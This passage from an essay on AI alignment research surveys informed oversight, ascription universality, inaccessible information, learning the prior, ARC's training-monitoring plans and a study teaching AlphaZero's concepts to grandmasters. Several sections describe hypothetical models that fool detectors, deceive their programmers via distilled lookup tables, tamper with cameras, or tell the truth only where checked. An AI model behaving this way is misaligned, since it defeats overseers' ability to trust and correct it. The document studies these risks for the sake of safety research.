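Dai then guessed that the overseer was at a disadvantage because training had built information from all the past data into the agent, while she started each evaluation from the same fixed state of knowledge. Access to the training data might therefore be all she needed. Christiano answered that access doesn't guarantee she could use the data as well as the agent does. Gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights during training, has already extracted whatever helped the agent succeed, and nobody knows how to show that the overseer's own procedure would find all of it. Christiano thought her access to the data meant only that informed oversight wasn't obviously impossible.

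Dai's remedy would give the overseer the information the model has, but Christiano objects that the model would still have done more computation on that information. His objection seems right for a large model, since no person could even read all the text it was trained on.

Dai also pointed out that people run the same risk without any AI. Somebody with an imperfect detector of network attacks might try many defences and keep one that seems to work only because it fools the detector. Christiano thought that people who make sophisticated decisions usually understand why those decisions work, unless they got lucky or ran a very powerful search. Training is a very powerful search that adjusts billions of weights over many thousands of steps, so it is far more likely than a person trying twenty defences to find something that fools the detector.

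Dai also worried that understanding a model would take too much work. If the overseer had to follow everything that training put into it, she would in effect be programming it by hand, and hand-written programs seldom compete with trained ones. Christiano's counterexample was linear regression, which predicts one quantity as a weighted sum of others. Suppose a program fits house prices to floor area and distance from the city centre, using 10,000 sales. Running the regression is much easier than choosing the weights by hand, yet the result probably relies on nothing that the overseer doesn't know, since she can read from it how much each extra square metre adds to the price. Informed oversight requires her to know the facts that a model relies on, but not everything about how it works. A regression with two weights is a very easy case, though, and the example doesn't show that she could do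 the same for a model with a hundred billion.

### What it means to be better informed

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) tried to define when an overseer knows enough. His definition compares a question-answering system A, such as a team of people with AI assistants, with an arbitrary computation C.

A's beliefs are the answers it gives to questions. C may not answer questions at all, so Christiano allows every reasonable way of inferring beliefs from its behaviour. If a program outputs 1 for 113,327, and would have output 0 had the number been composite, one can say that the program "knows" 113,327 is prime. A chess program's moves likewise imply judgements about who is winning. Christiano doesn't define "reasonable" formally, but he requires that the method of inferring beliefs not do the hard work itself.

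Let E stand for the expectations of the person comparing the two, E₁ for A's beliefs and E₂ for C's. From that person's point of view, A dominates C if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

A dominates C if someone who learns C's beliefs still defers to A. Suppose A estimates a 2% chance that two drugs together cause fainting, while C's behaviour implies 20%. If A dominates C, a person who sees both figures will still settle on 2%, because she trusts that A's estimate already reflects anything useful in C. Christiano calls a system ascription universal if it dominates every computation.

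The definition is based on trust rather than accuracy because no system could be more accurate than C on every question. Even learning a true fact moves some estimates in the wrong direction, and C may also be right by luck. An overseer who meets the standard therefore has no reason to expect C to trick her, though it still could. The standard also depends on who compares A and C, because A has to know everything that person knows. A system that satisfies the developer's engineers might therefore not satisfy a doctor. Christiano regarded this dependence as a flaw that a better definition would probably remove.

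No fixed overseer A can dominate every computation C, because some C will always have more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore lets the overseer grow with the task and writes A[C] for the version that deals with C. A[C] may use C as a hint, for example by inspecting a network's weights throughout training. But it should be only slightly more powerful than C, much as a universal computer can run any other computer's programs with a modest slowdown. In the comments, Christiano described the goal as a system with a budget of k × n that dominates one with a budget of n, for some constant k above 1. If budgets were in FLOP and k were 2, overseeing the first section's training run would take 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP. If the requirement grew with the square of n, it would take about 4×10⁴⁹ FLOP, which would be infeasible.

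An overseer can use more computation per judgement than the agent uses per action and still use less in total, if she judges few enough actions. If she uses ten times as much per judgement, her total stays below the agent's as long as she judges fewer than one action in ten.

C has to include the training process because the reasons for trusting a model come from how it was trained. Suppose C searches through simple programs for one that labels a set of pictures correctly, then runs that program on a new picture. On its own, the program is an arbitrary rule. But someone who knows how well it did on the labelled pictures has reason to believe what it implies about the new one, and A must be able to match those beliefs.

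The difficulty depends on what the search finds. If it finds a method that deduces its answers from assumptions, such as that Bob's eyes twitch more when he lies, A can test how well the assumptions explain the past data and then follow the deductions. If the method simulates a room atom by atom, A also has to work out which atoms are Bob. Christiano's most difficult example forecasts the stock market by filling in a large grid of numbers to maximize a mathematical function under a long list of constraints. One number is the forecast, and the others correspond to facts about the world that nobody has labelled. A can easily learn that the forecasts are good, but to learn the other facts it must discover what each row of the grid stands for. Christiano hoped that this would be little harder than finding the method, but had no proof.

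### Hubinger's lookup table

Hubinger (2019), in *Nuances with ascription universality*, described how someone could apply the definition and reach the wrong conclusion. In the example, a system reasons about how to deceive its programmers, and someone records its output for every possible input in a table. The table gives the same deceptive answers without doing any reasoning, so an overseer who looks only at what happens inside it will find no hidden reasoning and may decide that it is safe. Real models aren't giant tables, but Hubinger expected that distillation could produce something similar, with a powerful system choosing the answers and a smaller model storing them.

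Christiano replied that the table is easy to dominate, but that the overseer needs to understand the training process that produced it, which may be much harder. The two largely agree on the practical result, which is that even if researchers could make every part of a finished network transparent, that might not be enough if they still couldn't understand its training.

A buyer of logarithm tables could recalculate any entry, so the motives of the people who calculated them didn't matter. An overseer can't check a table of medical advice that way, so she has more reason to ask how its entries were produced.

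### Inaccessible information

In 2020 Christiano described the related problem of inaccessible information. Information is accessible if the overseer can check it with the help of other accessible information, or if a model that learns to report checkable things would also report it correctly. For example, what Alice will say next is accessible because the overseer can wait and listen, but her thoughts probably aren't, even if the model represents them in detail to predict her words.

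The overseer may have all the data from which the model inferred Alice's thoughts, but she can't tell whether an answer reports what the model inferred. The problem therefore needn't involve an information gap, despite its name.

Suppose a developer trains the model to answer questions about Alice's thoughts, and penalizes answers that are implausible or contradict one another. The model could do well by translating its internal picture of Alice into words. It could do at least as well by following what Christiano calls the instrumental policy, which is to work out which answer the developer would find most convincing. The instrumental policy might even be easier to learn, because it doesn't require a way to translate the internal picture into words.

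*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses cameras to illustrate the danger. A model predicts what the cameras will show, and a planning program chooses actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may represent the tampering, since it affects the pictures, but nothing in the predicted pictures looks wrong.

An overseer may not be able to tell from a system's track record whether to trust it. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan stated many theorems without proving them. Suppose an AI does the same, and every statement that people manage to check is true. That record fits a system whose statements are true in general, but it fits equally well with one whose statements are true only where the overseer can check them. Christiano thought she could still trust the system if general truthfulness had been the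 more likely hypothesis from the start. Dai objected that the other hypothesis could end up with a probability of almost 50%. At those odds, a plan that relied on ten independent judgements would have all ten right about once in a thousand times. Christiano questioned the figure, and saw a risk of catastrophe only if the system was also working towards some harmful end.

An overseer could refuse to use anything she can't check, but Christiano expected that to be a severe handicap. A company that based every decision on tests with easily measured results would let its code decay and use up its customers' goodwill, because the tests would detect neither problem.

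### A guide that people can use

Christiano proposed a remedy in 2020, called learning the prior. Instead of leaving the lessons of the data in a network's weights, it searches for a written guide from which people can make the predictions themselves. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains a simplified version using photographs of dogs. In the labelled photographs, every husky is standing on snow. In the new ones, some are on grass, and the people available to label them don't know the breeds. A network trained in the usual way might learn that a picture with a white lower half shows a husky. People would find it more plausible that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf. The method uses that preference:

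1. A search program proposes a guide z, such as a description of each breed.
2. People judge how plausible z is, and how likely each known label would be if z were true. Models learn to imitate these judgements, because the search needs far more of them than people could make.
3. The search looks for the guide z\* with the highest value of log P(z) + Σ log P(y|x, z), where x is a photograph, y is its label, and the sum covers all the labelled photographs.
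4. People use z\* to label a random sample of the new photographs.
5. Another model learns to imitate those labels and does the rest.

The model in step 5 learns from the same collection of photographs that it will label, so it never has to extrapolate from snow to grass. People do that when they apply the guide.

With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits. If people find the wolf description a thousand times as plausible as the snow rule, the description starts about 10 bits ahead and wins if both fit the known labels equally well. But if the snow rule fits 10,000 photographs better by an average of 0.002 bits each, it gains 20 bits and wins instead. That could easily happen, since people may recognize snow more reliably than a resemblance to a wolf. So people's judgments of plausibility can only decide between guides that fit the data almost equally well.

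The guide is amortized computation in a form that people can use. Barnes contrasts it with debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge. Each time a question depends on a regularity in the whole training set, the debaters might have to go through all the data. Otherwise the judge must distrust the answer or hope it is correct. Going through the data once, in advance, could save an enormous amount of computation.

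Nobody knows how much computation the search for a guide would take. Training improves a model's weights through small steps in a calculated direction, which isn't possible with text. Christiano thought that a guide to complex beliefs might be many orders of magnitude longer than the model. If it were trillions of words long, another model would have to generate passages on request, and people would need AI help to use them. In the simplest version, predictions made with the guide would also be worse than those of someone who had spent years practising on the data.

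Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the photographs from written instructions, which would have to explain how to detect edges pixel by pixel. The guide could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, for example that neuron 327 detects dogs' ears. People could then leave the basic vision to the network and judge whether the annotated parts fit together. If the supposed husky detector responded to snow alone, they would reject the annotation. It is an open question whether annotations could cover everything a large network has learned.

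Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, doubted in a comment that people could judge whether a long guide is plausible, because its claims might interact in complicated ways. Barnes conceded that people aren't necessarily good at this, but saw no better judges than people with AI assistance, who might only have to compare one guide with another. The lack of a better alternative is a good reason to rely on them, but their judgements may still not be good enough.

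Learning the prior is a direct attempt to reach inaccessible information. A model's explanation of an answer may have nothing to do with how the model arrived at it, but a guide scores well only if it helps people predict the known data, so one that merely sounded convincing would do badly. The method is weakest for statements in the guide that don't affect those predictions, because they are judged only on plausibility. Christiano thought the method could solve the problem, but said the argument for it was nowhere near convincing. Barnes describes it as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

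Rare failures would remain even if the method worked. Suppose the final model learns from N human answers and then answers 10N further questions of the same kind. If it gives a disastrous answer to any given question with probability 1/(10N), it has about a 90% chance of giving none in the N training questions and a 63% chance of giving at least one in the next 10N. When a reader raised this problem, Christiano agreed that it needed a separate solution.

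### Recording structure while it forms

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the organization's plans in 2026, describes a way to follow the training instead:

1. A program monitors the training run and detects structure as it enters the weights.
2. It turns this structure into advice for an estimator, a second program that deduces the model's behaviour from its weights.
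3. The estimator combines the weights, the advice and a description of likely inputs to calculate the chance of a catastrophic failure.
4. Developers train the model to reduce that chance.

The estimator is meant to detect failures too rare to appear in any sample. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so measuring it by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ trials. Someone who knows how the failure depends on the three conditions can measure each one separately, using about three million trials in total.

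An estimator of this kind must never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a model has 2ⁿ possible inputs, a rough argument from its structure suggests an average output of 0, and 100 test inputs all produce an output of 1. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1, but this estimator would give 100/2ⁿ unless its advice included a reason to expect the other outputs to be 1 as well. This rule guards against models that behave well on tested inputs and badly on others.

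The program has to watch the training because the finished weights might be impossible to interpret. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns more from its code than from its outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm this way, studying them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. A program that watched the training might still have recorded the structure as it formed.

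The Alignment Research Center conjectures that every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm that takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. If the two took equally long, running both would take twice as long as training alone, which the Center considers well worthwhile to avoid catastrophe. But the conjecture allows any constant, so explaining could take fifty times as long as training. An auditor who arrived after training had finished would also have to repeat the run to observe it.

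A short program could produce AlphaZero's network, but it would run slowly. The Alignment Research Center suggests that the advice in this case could be a series of increasingly long programs, each of which produces the network faster than the last. Logical depth involves the same trade-off between a program's length and its running time.

So far, the Center has an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does. The Center has made much less progress on finding and describing structure. According to the 2026 account, the researchers don't fully understand a single non-trivial example, and continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

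Even with complete success, the overseer would not learn what the model had learned. The explanation might be as large as the network and just as hard to read, and only the estimator would use it. The overseer would receive a probability of disaster. She would not have to ask the model what it knows, which avoids one difficulty with inaccessible information, but someone would still have to define a disaster. If the definition depended on camera images, the estimator could correctly report a low probability while the model tampered with the cameras. According to the 2026 account, the question of what to align a model to is the most neglected part of the Center's work.

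### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

An experiment in chess provides more direct evidence that people can learn something new from the inside of a network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for ideas that AlphaZero uses and human players don't. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines it had considered. Let z⁺ be the list of numbers inside one layer of the network at some point in the better line, and z⁻ the list at the same point in a worse one. The researchers looked for a vector v with

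v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every point, and kept its entries as small as possible in total, which makes most of them zero. Such a vector may represent the idea behind the plan.

The researchers then tested whether they could teach each idea to an early version of AlphaZero whose moves matched the final version's in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the idea. They trained this early version on some of those positions and checked whether its moves improved on the others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. To exclude ideas that people already use, they kept a vector only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games. That removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

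Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. They tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. The researchers never told them what the ideas were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
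| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

One puzzle shows how unnatural some of the ideas look to people. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a sensible move by ordinary principles. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, so that Black would attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which is normally a bad trade. Here it leaves White better because the pawn's move to h6 has exposed Black's king, but White would be lost if the pawn had not moved.

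The scores rose on 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea, with a standard error (a measure of how much an average varies by chance) of 0.12. That standard error seems too low. If 13 whole-number changes follow this pattern and add up to 11 puzzles, their standard error must be at least about 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of seven, which makes the evidence much weaker.

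The study also had no comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues think players of this strength look for such moves anyway, but they present the study only as a proof of concept.

The experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers selected the ideas for being teachable and looked only for ideas that a single vector could represent. Other studies of chess networks have had mixed results. The probes in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* could read many human concepts from the network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts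 such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which drive its strong play. An overseer may therefore have the most trouble reading the layers that contribute most to a network's performance.

Schut and colleagues found it hard to say what the puzzles for one idea had in common, so the grandmasters learned a skill without a rule they could examine. The scoring also measured agreement with AlphaZero, so a grandmaster who learned one of AlphaZero's mistakes would have gained points for it. The Go expert who learned the attacker's strategy against KataGo faced a stricter test, because the strategy had to win games under the rules of Go.
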